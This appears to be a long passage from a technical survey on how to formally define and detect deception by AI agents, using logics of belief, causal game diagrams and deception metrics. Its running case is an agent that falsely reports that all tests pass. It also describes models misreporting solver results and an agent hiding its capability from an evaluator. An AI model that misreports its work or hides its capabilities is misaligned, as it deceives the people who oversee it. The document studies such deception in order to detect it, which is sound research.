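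This example has two worlds: *fail*, where the tests failed, and *pass*, where they all passed. Agent a has seen the results, so in each world it considers only that world possible. The developer p has not seen them and considers both worlds possible.

Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, gives a rule for what happens when a tells p that σ. The speaker's relation stays as it was. The hearer's relation keeps only the steps that lead to worlds where the speaker believes σ. Since a believes σ only at *pass*, p loses its steps to *fail*:

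| World | σ | Open to a | Open to p before | Open to p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *fail* | false | *fail* | *fail*, *pass* | *pass* |
| *pass* | true | *pass* | *fail*, *pass* | *pass* |

If the tests passed, the report is truthful, and p now correctly believes σ. If they failed, the report is a lie, and four formulas are true at *fail* afterwards:

- B_p σ: p believes that the tests pass.
- B_p B_a σ: p believes that a believes it too.
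- B_a ¬σ: a still believes that σ is false.
- B_a B_p σ: a believes that p believes σ.

These are the same relations for a and p at w1 and w2 that we wrote by hand in the earlier three-world model to fit the story. Here they follow from the message.

The truthful report and the lie change the relations in the same way, but the speaker a must believe σ to send a truthful report (B_a σ) and believe ¬σ to send a lie (B_a ¬σ). If a believes neither, van Ditmarsch calls the message a bluff, and Sakama and colleagues call it bullshit. Van Ditmarsch leaves out the intention to deceive, so b would still have to establish that separately.

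An older rule for announcements deletes every world where the message is false. That works for true announcements, but a lie would delete the actual world. We also cannot treat a's lie as an outsider falsely announcing "a believes σ", because everyone would then lose their steps to *fail*, including a, who would have no open world left.

### What the lie depends on

Write [lie]ψ for "after a lies to p that σ, ψ is true", and [truth]ψ for the same with a truthful report. If the speaker does not have the required belief, the formula counts as true, because the message cannot occur. Van Ditmarsch proves that

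[lie] B_p ψ ↔ (B_a ¬σ → B_p [truth] ψ)

In other words, p believes after the lie whatever p expected to be true after a truthful report. With similar axioms for the other cases, we can rewrite any formula about messages as a formula about beliefs before them. For ψ = σ this takes three steps:

1. [lie] B_p σ ↔ (B_a ¬σ → B_p [truth] σ), by the axiom.
2. [truth] σ ↔ (B_a σ → σ), since a message does not change the test results.
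3. [lie] B_p σ ↔ (B_a ¬σ → B_p(B_a σ → σ)), from 1 and 2.

If a believes σ is false, its lie convinces p of σ exactly when p already believes "if a believes σ, then σ is true". The update rule assumes that p trusts a's honesty, but the starting model has to include p's trust in a's competence. Suppose p also considers possible a third world, *mistaken*, where the tests failed but a misread the log and believes σ. p still considers that world possible after the report, so p believes that a believes σ without believing σ itself.

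Some lies can succeed even though the listener cannot believe the whole message afterwards. Suppose a falsely tells p, "All tests pass, and you don't believe it yet." Afterwards p believes σ, that all tests pass, so p can no longer believe the second half. Van Ditmarsch counts such a lie as successful if p comes to believe σ. A definition of deceiving that requires p to believe the whole message would exclude this case.

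### Adding the reviewer

The rule so far treats all hearers alike. To give b a different view of the same message, we need an *event model*. It lists the events that might be taking place, the condition under which each can occur, and, for each agent, which events that agent leaves open. Two events are enough here:

- *truth*: a truthfully reports σ. The condition is B_a σ.
- *lie*: a lies that σ. The condition is B_a ¬σ.

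To update the model, we pair each world with each event that can occur in it. An agent considers a pair possible if it considered both the world and the event possible. There are only two pairs: *fail* with *lie*, and *pass* with *truth*. Agent a can tell the two events apart, but agent p always takes the event to be *truth*.

In one version, b has read the test log but does not assume that a is honest, so it considers both events possible. At *fail*, b considers only *fail* possible, and *truth* cannot occur there, so b concludes that the report was a lie. In the other version, b has not read the log and accepts the report as true, as p does.

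| After the lie | b has read the log | b trusts the report |
|---|---|---|
| B_b ¬σ | true | false |
| B_b B_a ¬σ | true | false |
| B_b B_p σ | true | true |

The first b recognises the lie only because it assumes that a knew the results. If b also considers *mistaken* possible, that world pairs with *truth*, and b can no longer distinguish a lie from an honest error. The last row also depends on an assumption, because we built p's trust into both events. For b to doubt whether p was fooled, we have to add events in which p checks the log.

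### When the hearer already believes the opposite

Now suppose p has read the log and believes that the tests failed, so p considers only *fail* possible. The message removes p's accessibility links to *fail*, leaving no world that p considers possible. B_p φ is then true for every formula φ, so p believes both σ and ¬σ. This violates axiom D of KD45, which requires consistent beliefs.

True messages can cause the same breakdown. After a's lie, p considers only *pass* possible. If b then truthfully tells p that the tests failed, p rules out *pass* too and has no possible worlds left. Under this rule, messages only remove steps, so telling p the truth cannot correct its false belief, and no later message can repair the breakdown.

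Thielscher and Son (2026) write in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is no established theory of how to revise a model of several agents' beliefs. They point out that when an agent's beliefs are contradicted, only that agent's beliefs become inconsistent. The model as a whole stays consistent because the actual world still determines whether each formula is true.

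One remedy is to let p ignore any message that contradicts what it believes. Van Ditmarsch calls such hearers sceptical. A sceptical p who has read the log still believes ¬σ, though its beliefs about a may change. If the speaker does not know what p believed beforehand, it may be unsure whether the lie worked.

Another remedy is to rank the worlds by plausibility and let p believe whatever is true at the most plausible ones. A message then moves worlds up or down the ranking without removing any. Suppose p believes that the tests failed and that the licence server is running, with this ranking:

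1. tests failed, server running
2. tests passed, server running
3. tests failed, server down
4. tests passed, server down

If p accepts the report, the two worlds where the tests passed move above the two where they failed, and each pair keeps its old order. The new ranking is 2, 4, 1, 3, so p now believes σ and still believes that the server is running.

| Hearer | Undecided, then hears the lie | Has read the log, then hears the lie | Fooled by the lie, then hears b's correction |
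|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | believes σ | believes everything | believes everything |
| Sceptical | believes σ | believes ¬σ | believes σ |
| Revising | believes σ | believes σ | believes ¬σ |

We want p to reject the lie if it has already read the log, and to accept the correction if it has been fooled. The sceptical hearer rejects both because it believes whoever spoke first, while the revising hearer accepts both because it believes whoever spoke last.

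Ranking events as well as worlds by plausibility gives a better answer. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) describes an update that applies the ranking of events first and uses the old ranking of worlds to decide between equally plausible events. If p finds *truth* and *lie* equally plausible when a reports, p keeps its earlier view of the tests. If p finds it more plausible that b is truthful, p accepts b's correction. We have to put these degrees of trust into the model ourselves, so b needs evidence of whom p trusted before it can use the logic to calculate what p believes.

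### Weakening a belief without reversing it

A careful reviewer may write only that σ *might* be false. That report should leave p undecided, but Belardinelli and Zhang show that plausibility rankings cannot properly represent such a change. Rankings also imply that every agent is right about its own beliefs, which is doubtful for a language model.

An alternative operation directly changes the relations between worlds. If p believes σ, a warning that σ might be false adds worlds where σ is false to those p considers possible. If p does not believe σ, nothing changes. After a's lie, the warning makes p consider both *pass* and *fail* possible again. If b then states firmly that the tests failed, the ordinary update removes *pass*, and p believes ¬σ without ever having inconsistent beliefs. The firm statement alone did not achieve this. However, the operation satisfies only some of the standard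 principles for giving up beliefs, and it can fail to remove the belief.

Thielscher and Son instead ask what any good method of revision should achieve. They adapt the AGM postulates, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, to several agents. For example, the agent should believe the new information, and its beliefs should stay consistent if the information is consistent. They prove that a simple method, full-meet revision, satisfies all the adapted postulates. When new information contradicts any old belief, the classical single-agent version of this method drops every old belief and keeps only what follows from the new information. After learning that the tests failed, p would also stop believing that the licence server is running. A method can therefore satisfy the postulates and still describe a sensible principal poorly.

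Modeling a private change in belief requires more worlds. If p quietly opens the log, p's beliefs should change, but a's beliefs about p should not. To add a belief for one agent, Thielscher and Son copy the whole model, change that agent's steps in the copy, and leave the other agents' steps pointing to the original. The model can therefore double in size each time an agent learns something privately.

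### Letting a program do the checking

Even short conversations are hard to work through by hand once speakers can lie. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3.

1. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number.
2. Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne believes him and concludes that he has 1. With 1, Bill would have known that she had 0 or 2, and her first statement would have ruled out 0.
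3. Anne says, mistakenly, that she now knows his number.
4. Bill thought that Anne had 2 or 4. With 4 she would not have believed him, so she must have 2.

Bill now does know Anne's number, so what he said in step 2 has become true.

A *model checker* is a program that takes a model and a formula and returns whether the formula is true in the model. SMCDEL is a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic. Tang and Belle (2024), in *ToM-LM*, show its input format, which has four parts:

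- VARS lists the basic facts. We need only one, σ.
- LAW is a condition that every world must satisfy. "Top" means no restriction.
- OBS states which facts each agent observes. Here a observes σ and p observes nothing.
- VALID? introduces the formula to check, which may include announcements.

SMCDEL computes the possible combinations of facts from LAW, so it does not need a list of worlds. But this simple format cannot represent a deceived principal, because an agent in it never rules out the actual world. The agent considers possible every world that matches the actual one on the facts it observes (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*).

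A more general format gives each agent a formula linking two worlds, with a prime (′) marking facts in the second. Before the report, p's formula is true of every pair of worlds. After the lie, it is σ′, so p considers possible exactly the worlds where σ is true. Agent a's formula is σ ↔ σ′, so a considers possible only worlds with the actual test results.

A *theorem prover* checks whether a conclusion follows from some premises in every model. We would use one to test whether "p believes σ, and σ is false" always follows from our definition of deceiving, and a model checker to find out whether p believes σ in one session. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) gives proof rules that a theorem prover could use. These rules are for knowledge, so they would need changes to cover a principal with false beliefs.

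The cost of model checking depends on how we describe the model. Behnke and colleagues report these results:

| What the formulas can express | Worlds listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or belief only | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Public announcements too | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Event models too | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The compact description looks worse only because the input is much smaller. For thirty tests, it lists thirty facts instead of every combination of results. Behnke and colleagues therefore recommend writing the compact description without first listing the worlds.

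A formula is satisfiable if at least one model makes it true. Carsten Lutz showed in 2006 that deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for several agents with public announcements. Guillaume Aucher and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2013 that it is NEXPTIME-complete with event models, which means that even checking a correctly guessed answer can take exponential time.

Planning questions are harder still, such as whether any sequence of messages would let a convince p of σ without b noticing the lie. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows that questions of this form are undecidable in general, so no program can answer all of them. An auditor can still search every sequence up to a fixed length.

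### Language models as translators

Someone has to write the model before a program can check it, and several groups have used language models to do this. In an early experiment, Tang and Belle had GPT-3.5 translate puzzles into SMCDEL's format. The puzzles came from *MindGames* (2023), which generates them from templates, such as one about people who draw cards and then hear announcements. They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 puzzles and also tested it after fine-tuning (further training) on 150 others.

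| Method | Usable output | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 answers directly | 99.5% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 translates, SMCDEL answers | 78% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned model answers directly | 100% | 76% |
| Fine-tuned model translates, SMCDEL answers | 94.5% | 91% |

The solver helped only once the model had learned the format. After fine-tuning, about 96% of the translations that ran gave the right answer. But the fine-tuning puzzles came from the same templates as the test puzzles, and the underlying logic is a logic of knowledge, in which people can be ignorant but never deceived. These results therefore provide little evidence about cases like a's report.

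Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, used the logic in training instead. They used a simulator to calculate the correct beliefs at each step of 20,000 stories, then trained a model on the results to score reasoning steps. At test time, a separate small language model produced up to 1,024 lines of reasoning, and they used the scores to choose an answer. This raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 47.4% to 81.0%. No solver checks the final answer, so a high score does not guarantee that the reasoning is valid.

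In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate stories into a planning language with seven actions, including "tell". A program then tracked where everything was and what each character had seen or heard. GPT-4o used this record to answer questions about beliefs and goals.

| | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.4% | 41.8% |
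| With translated events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| With translated events and the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

In one failure, the translation labelled a kitchen cabinet as a location, so the program rejected the action of opening it. GPT-4o then had to answer from a record in which the character had seen no cabinets. But of the 40 failures that Yi and colleagues examined, only 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record. In the other 27, the record was right and GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it inferred that a woman who saw some chips and left them was looking for chips. The record also shows only that p heard a report, so the language model must determine whether p believed it.

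*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to the updates in this section, a system for long conversations. The system uses GPT-4o to sort utterances into eight operations. For instance, an observation becomes an announcement, and a hypothesis becomes a change in plausibility. A program applies the operations and records which claims depend on which others. If p later learns that r was false, such a record would show which of p's decisions depended on r.

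On a test where later facts replace earlier ones, five language models answered between 46% and 95% of simple questions correctly without this system, and between 94% and 98% with it. For those scores, the benchmark supplied the updates. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text instead, the system still did better than ordinary retrieval. The paper proves that the program handles the record correctly, but not that GPT-4o recorded what people meant.

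Translation accuracy also depends heavily on the target language. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B translated sentences about beliefs into a formal language, with a grammar restricting its output. Its translations were equivalent to the correct formula 91% of the time, compared with 42% for a lower-level version of the language.

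### How translations go wrong

Many errors are ones that human students also make. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists "and" in place of "if", a missing negation, "some" in place of "every", and a reversed conditional. Errors in longer texts also include invented, omitted and contradictory premises. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found invented axioms, such as obligations with no basis in the text.

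*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that do not run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The second kind is more dangerous because it produces no error message. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a logic textbook and found that letting a model revise its work in a loop made more of its output compile but did not make more of it correct.

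In the running case, b could easily make this kind of mistake by encoding r as a public announcement of σ. The file runs, and SMCDEL confirms that p *knows* σ afterwards, because the encoding has turned the lie into a true announcement. One extra query exposes the error, because in this encoding a could not have sent r if the tests had failed.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) automatically checks a language model's translations of sentences into first-order logic. It applies fixed rules to a grammatical analysis of each sentence to derive reference formulas, then uses a solver to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. A similar check for beliefs would also have to cover who heard each message and whom they trusted, but sentences often leave this out.

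Language models can also misreport a solver's result. *Know Your Limits* describes models that presented "entailment" or "contradiction" as the solver's result without running the code, which returned "neutral" when it was run. If b says that a solver confirmed its accusation against a, p should ask for the input file and run the solver on it.

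## Defining belief, intention and deception by behaviour

A program can calculate how a report changes p's beliefs, but someone has to supply the starting beliefs. Another approach describes the situation as a game, without attitude operators, and defines belief and intention by what an agent would do if some part of the game were different. The reviewing agent, b, can often rerun an agent under changed conditions, so these definitions are closer to something b could test.

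### Games as causal diagrams

The game is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe three kinds:

- Chance variables take their values with fixed probabilities, such as whether the tests pass.
- Decision variables are the agents' choices, such as what a reports.
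- Utility variables are numbers that measure how well each agent does.

An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing. A policy specifies the agent's choice for everything it might observe. Once every agent has a policy, we can calculate the probability of each outcome and each agent's expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

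### The three definitions

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate three definitions that refer only to behaviour:

- **Belief.** An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently on observing that φ is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed, it would be content with another policy.
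- **Deception.** S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ, φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

The definition of intention builds on one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under that definition, an agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good when the variable is fixed at the value the agent's actual action would give it. The variable must also belong to a minimal set for which this is true, which excludes side effects. The agent then intends the variable to take the best value the agent considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

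Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the step in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention that picks the best value. Suppose the best outcome for a recommender algorithm is that its user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot influence. The definition counts that outcome as intended, but not the ordinary viewing that the algorithm chose its recommendations to produce. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision causes it, according to the agent's own model.

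### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It observes its own type, then defends or retreats. A target sees this action, but not the signaller's type, and decides whether to attack.

The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack. It also gets 1 for the action its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

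In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller's expected utility is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. An honest signaller would defend when strong and get 3. When weak, it would retreat and get 1, because the target would attack. Its expected utility would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, slightly less than in equilibrium.

Suppose we guarantee that the target will not attack. An honest signaller then gets 3 whatever its type, while one that always defends still gets 2.9. The signaller would do better by being honest, so it intends the target not to attack.

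We can now check whether a weak signaller deceives the target about φ, "the signaller is strong":

1. The signaller intends the target's decision not to attack, as we have just calculated.
2. The target believes φ. It does not attack, just as if it had observed a strong signaller, and it would have attacked on observing a weak one. Since the signaller is weak, φ is false.
3. The signaller does not believe φ. It defends, as it would on observing that it is strong, but it also defends on observing that it is weak.

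All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

The target's belief is weaker than the word suggests. Both types of signaller defend in equilibrium, so seeing a defence leaves the target's probability that the signaller is strong at 0.9. At that probability, not attacking is the better bet. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) uses "acceptance" for acting as though a proposition were certain. In this sense p accepts σ by merging the branch, even if p would say only that the tests probably pass.

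### The signaller's missing belief

By the same definition, the weak signaller does not believe that it is weak either, so it has no belief about its own type. It has observed its type, but it would act the same way if it were strong.

In the operator definitions, a liar believes the opposite of what it communicates, while a bullshitter believes neither what it communicates nor the opposite. The signaller's behaviour fits bullshit, even though it knows in the ordinary sense that it is weak, because a signaller that had never checked its type would also always defend. Likewise, if a writes "all tests pass" whatever the log contains, b may be able to show that a deceived p but cannot tell from this behaviour whether a knew about the failures or never looked at the log.

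A small change in wording can also change whether behaviour counts as deception. When Starace and colleagues adapt the third condition to algorithms, they add that the algorithm's "behavior would differ if φ were actually true". The weak signaller would behave the same way if it were strong, so it does not count as deceptive under this version.

Starace and colleagues also call a belief that makes no difference to behaviour "unidentifiable" from behaviour, which does not mean that the belief is absent. Looking at more behaviour can help identify it. Suppose the signaller also decides, out of the target's sight, whether to call for help, and calls only when it is weak. If we count both decisions, a weak signaller acts as though it had observed that it is weak, and would have acted differently on observing that it is strong. It therefore believes that it is weak. In the running case, b could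 check whether a went on to repair the failing code after reporting that all tests pass.

Another difficulty is deciding what the agent observes. According to Starace and colleagues, these definitions do not allow an agent to have a false belief about something it directly observes. Suppose a misreads a failing log and sincerely reports σ. If the diagram has an arrow from the test results to a's decision, a is treated as observing the results and reporting success whether or not the tests passed. Under the definitions, a then has no belief about σ, so it deceives p if it intended p to accept the report.

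To represent an honest mistake, we need another variable for what a took the log to show, and the arrow to a's decision must start from that variable. Then a believes σ, because it would have reported a failure if it had observed one. But b can't draw this diagram without knowing what a took the log to show, which is what b was trying to find out.

### Choosing the comparison policy

So far we have compared always defending only with honesty. The signaller has two other policies that involve no randomness:

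| Signaller's policy | Expected utility | With no attack guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If we compare always defending with always retreating, the signaller no longer intends to prevent an attack. Even if an attack were ruled out, retreating would give it a payoff of only 2.1, so it would still rather defend. The first condition for deception therefore fails, although the signaller's behaviour has not changed.

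This matters because Sahbane and colleagues use the check during training. Their "shield" accepts a new policy only if it is not deceptive relative to a reference policy, which must already be safe. In the war game, training produced the honest policy with the shield and the policy of always defending without it. But always retreating is also non-deceptive, and by the figures in the table, a shield that started from it would accept always defending as safe.

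The result also depends on which variables we include. Suppose we add a variable for whether the signaller takes the action its type prefers. Always retreating then also gives 2.9 if we fix both this variable and the target's decision at their values under always defending, but not if we fix only one of them. The signaller therefore intends both outcomes, and the check finds deception again.

A definition of intention that compares an action with every alternative can miss outcomes the agent intends. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist gets a utility of 1 for each school or clinic he supports, minus 1 for overhead. He chooses program 1, which supports five schools and four clinics and gives him 8, over program 2, which supports two schools and five clinics and gives him 6. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to program 2, which would then give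 him 9. The schools alone therefore explain his choice, and he does not count as intending to support the clinics. If we compare program 1 only with doing nothing, he counts as intending to support both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose which actions to compare against. They suggest starting with a default such as doing nothing, and sometimes adding what society would see as the moral choice. For a false report, the natural comparison is an accurate report, because b wants to know why a did not send one.

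### Side effects, names and equivalent contents

These definitions do well on test 7, where *a* foresees that sending *r* will wake *p*. If *p* were certain to wake anyway, *a* would still send *r*, so *a* does not intend to wake *p*.

The same method applies to the agent that writes "all tests pass" only to close a ticket. If it would write the line even if p were guaranteed to believe it anyway, it does not intend p to believe it. However, the definition of deception requires only that a intend p's decision. If p closes the ticket because p believes σ, and a intends p to close it, then a deceives p even though a does not intend p to believe σ.

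The result on test 4 depends on the diagram. If a single variable records whether the account is compromised, "deploy-bot is compromised" and "svc-114 is compromised" are the same proposition, so a cannot believe one without the other. If each name has its own variable, a can lock deploy-bot without locking svc-114, and the result is correct.

There is only one account, so the second diagram describes the world as a sees it. Ward and colleagues do the same for Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's model has separate variables for his uncle and the pedestrian, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. b can draw a's model this way only if b already knows which names a connects.

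Test 6 fails, as it does with possible worlds, because observing a fact is the same as observing any logically equivalent fact. A language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same fact, but the diagram does not represent wording.

Nested beliefs need a larger structure, because an ordinary diagram only works if all the agents know the game they are playing. In an example from Foxabbott and colleagues, an AI agent wants to be deployed and hides its high capability from an evaluator, believing the evaluator cannot see that capability. In fact the evaluator can see it, and refuses to deploy a dishonest agent. In the diagram of the actual game, the agent has no reason to hide anything. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore use a set of diagrams and give each agent probabilities over the set, which lets them represent what one agent believes about another's beliefs.

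### Testing intention in a language model

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. GPT-4 changed its answer once help was guaranteed, which is evidence that it had intended the user to get help.

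The test can misidentify an intention. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. More likely, the extra sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

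The same could happen if b reran a with the added sentence "p already believes that the tests pass." If a then reported the failures, the reason might be that a no longer needed to mislead p, but the added sentence might also have prompted agent a to recheck the log. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own model if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only for a strict gain. They consider it unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

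### Definitions without intention

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, drop intention and define deception by its effects, drawing on the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
2. The action is rational given the receiver's belief.
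3. The receiver's belief does not match the signaller's, though it need not be false.

The third condition still refers to the signaller's belief, so dropping intention does not remove the need to find out what a believed. It also fails test 2, because a may count as having deceived p when a's lie happens to be true and p has a true belief that a does not share.

Chen and colleagues use three further signs to separate deception from bullshit and from hallucination, meaning made-up content that serves no strategy. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as it benefits the signaller more, it recurs in similar situations, and it has a measurable effect on what the receiver believes and does. The first sign resembles the behavioural test for intention, since both concern whether the behaviour depends on what it achieves. Recurrence is a property of a pattern, so b could not use it to show that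 a single report was deceptive.

### Measuring how far a listener is misled

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, look only at the listener. They divide the situation into separate facts, each with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. A language model estimates the listener's belief in each fact before and after a conversation. *Belief misalignment* is then

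(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of utterances by the speaker

where the distance is the sum of the differences between the listener's beliefs and the true values. Suppose p's belief in σ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after a single report, and σ is false. The distance rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the score is 0.4.

Because the score adds up distances across facts, making one belief more accurate can cancel out making another less accurate. If the same report also raises p's belief that the code compiles from 0.5 to 0.9, and the code does compile, the total distance is 1.0 both before and after. The score is 0, although p is now badly wrong about the tests.

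Abdulhai and colleagues generated conversations between language models in four settings: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | how deceptive a judging model finds each utterance | 0.584 |
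| Falsehood count | share of utterances containing false information | 0.609 |
| Deception count | share of utterances the judging model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | how much the listener's beliefs change, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | how much further from the truth the listener ends up | 0.788 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best, though the gap between them is small. If we treat the conversations as 60 independent data points, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

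These results do not show that people ignore intention when they judge deception. In the house task, for instance, the instructions told the seller the true features of the house, so false statements were seldom due to ignorance. An honest mistake and a lie that mislead p equally would get the same score, so a fair comparison would have to include both.

The measure is still useful for training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reduce belief misalignment in the house task. Its belief misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but it also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

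### Should deception require intention?

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a definition of deception should consider how a system produces a misleading output, as well as the output itself. The paper's example is a system that tosses two fair coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and the other to decide whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, but nothing in the system selects the concealment for its effect on the user. Weighting the coins to make concealment more common would not change that. Shkolnikov accepts that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, but finds them too coarse to explain why a system produced a misleading output.

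*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also requires intention, defining deception by language models as a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) instead emphasises belief. It requires a deceiver to mislead another agent while privately representing the facts accurately. The weak signaller in the war game could meet that standard, but its choice to defend would not show whether it did.

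Chen and colleagues reply that intention is hard to establish. Researchers often infer it from a model's written reasoning, but it is uncertain whether that reasoning reflects a genuine intention. A definition based on effects lets them detect deception without settling that question. They agree that intention matters when a model has an explicit adversarial goal or its reasoning suggests a strategy.

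Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, connect the choice of definition to what we want to prevent. Developers can measure flattery and train against it without deciding whether the model means to deceive. Smith and colleagues want detectors to pick out strategic deception in particular, because a model that deceives strategically might try to defeat this measurement and training.

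Smith and colleagues separate strategy from habit by comparing a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside. The dog may be planning to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, b could rerun a with a principal who says they always read the test log themselves. If a still writes "all tests pass" when the log shows a failure, b has some evidence that the sentence is a habit rather than an attempt to change what p believes.

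## Deciding whether a belief formula is true of a language model

A logic of belief lets b work out what follows from B_a ¬σ, "a believes that the tests did not all pass". But when a is a language model, b also has to find out whether B_a ¬σ is true, which requires some idea of what would make it true.

### Behaviour or internal state

There are two main views of what makes a belief formula true of a language model. On the first, a belief is a useful summary of how a system acts and would act, as in the behavioural definition in the last section. On the second, to believe that the tests failed, agent a must also have an internal state that represents the failure, such as a pattern of activity in its network.

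In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) traces both answers to work from the 1970s on how to interpret a complete stranger. Donald Davidson wanted to derive the stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis used all the physical facts, including what goes on in the brain. For a language model, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones: the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about the environment. Developers have nearly all of these facts about a model, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person.

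The behavioural answer is easier to apply because b can rerun a without looking inside it. But very different systems can behave alike over the small sample that b sees. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex.

The second answer needs an account of when a state represents something. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, use, or both. A state carries information about failed tests if it tends to be active when tests have failed. It has the right use if it leads to behaviour that is appropriate when tests have failed, such as repairing the code.

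Researchers have checked both conditions in a network trained on the board game Othello. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, to tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. Correlations between activity and the board are easy to find, so they then altered the activity to match a white tile. The network's moves became better suited to a board with a white tile there, which is much better evidence that the activity represented the board.

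Neither answer requires deciding whether *a* has a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and Chalmers proposes "generalized propositional attitudes" to cover such cases. These attitudes are enough for *b*, who wants to explain a false report and predict the next one.

### Logging attitudes as sentences

Chalmers's main proposal is a system that would record a model's attitudes over time, which he calls thought logging. His sample log, for a chess program, contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. (Credence is degree of belief.) A log for a might contain these entries:

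- Judgement (credence 0.97): some tests failed.
- Goal: p believes that all tests pass.
- Action: send r.

After deciding how high a credence must be to count as belief, b could use these entries to fill in the belief, intention and communication that make up a lie.

A complete log might be infinite, because an agent that believes φ arguably also has a standing belief in "φ or ψ" for every ψ. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. Such a log would resemble one of Lorini's belief bases, and b could deduce what the entries imply.

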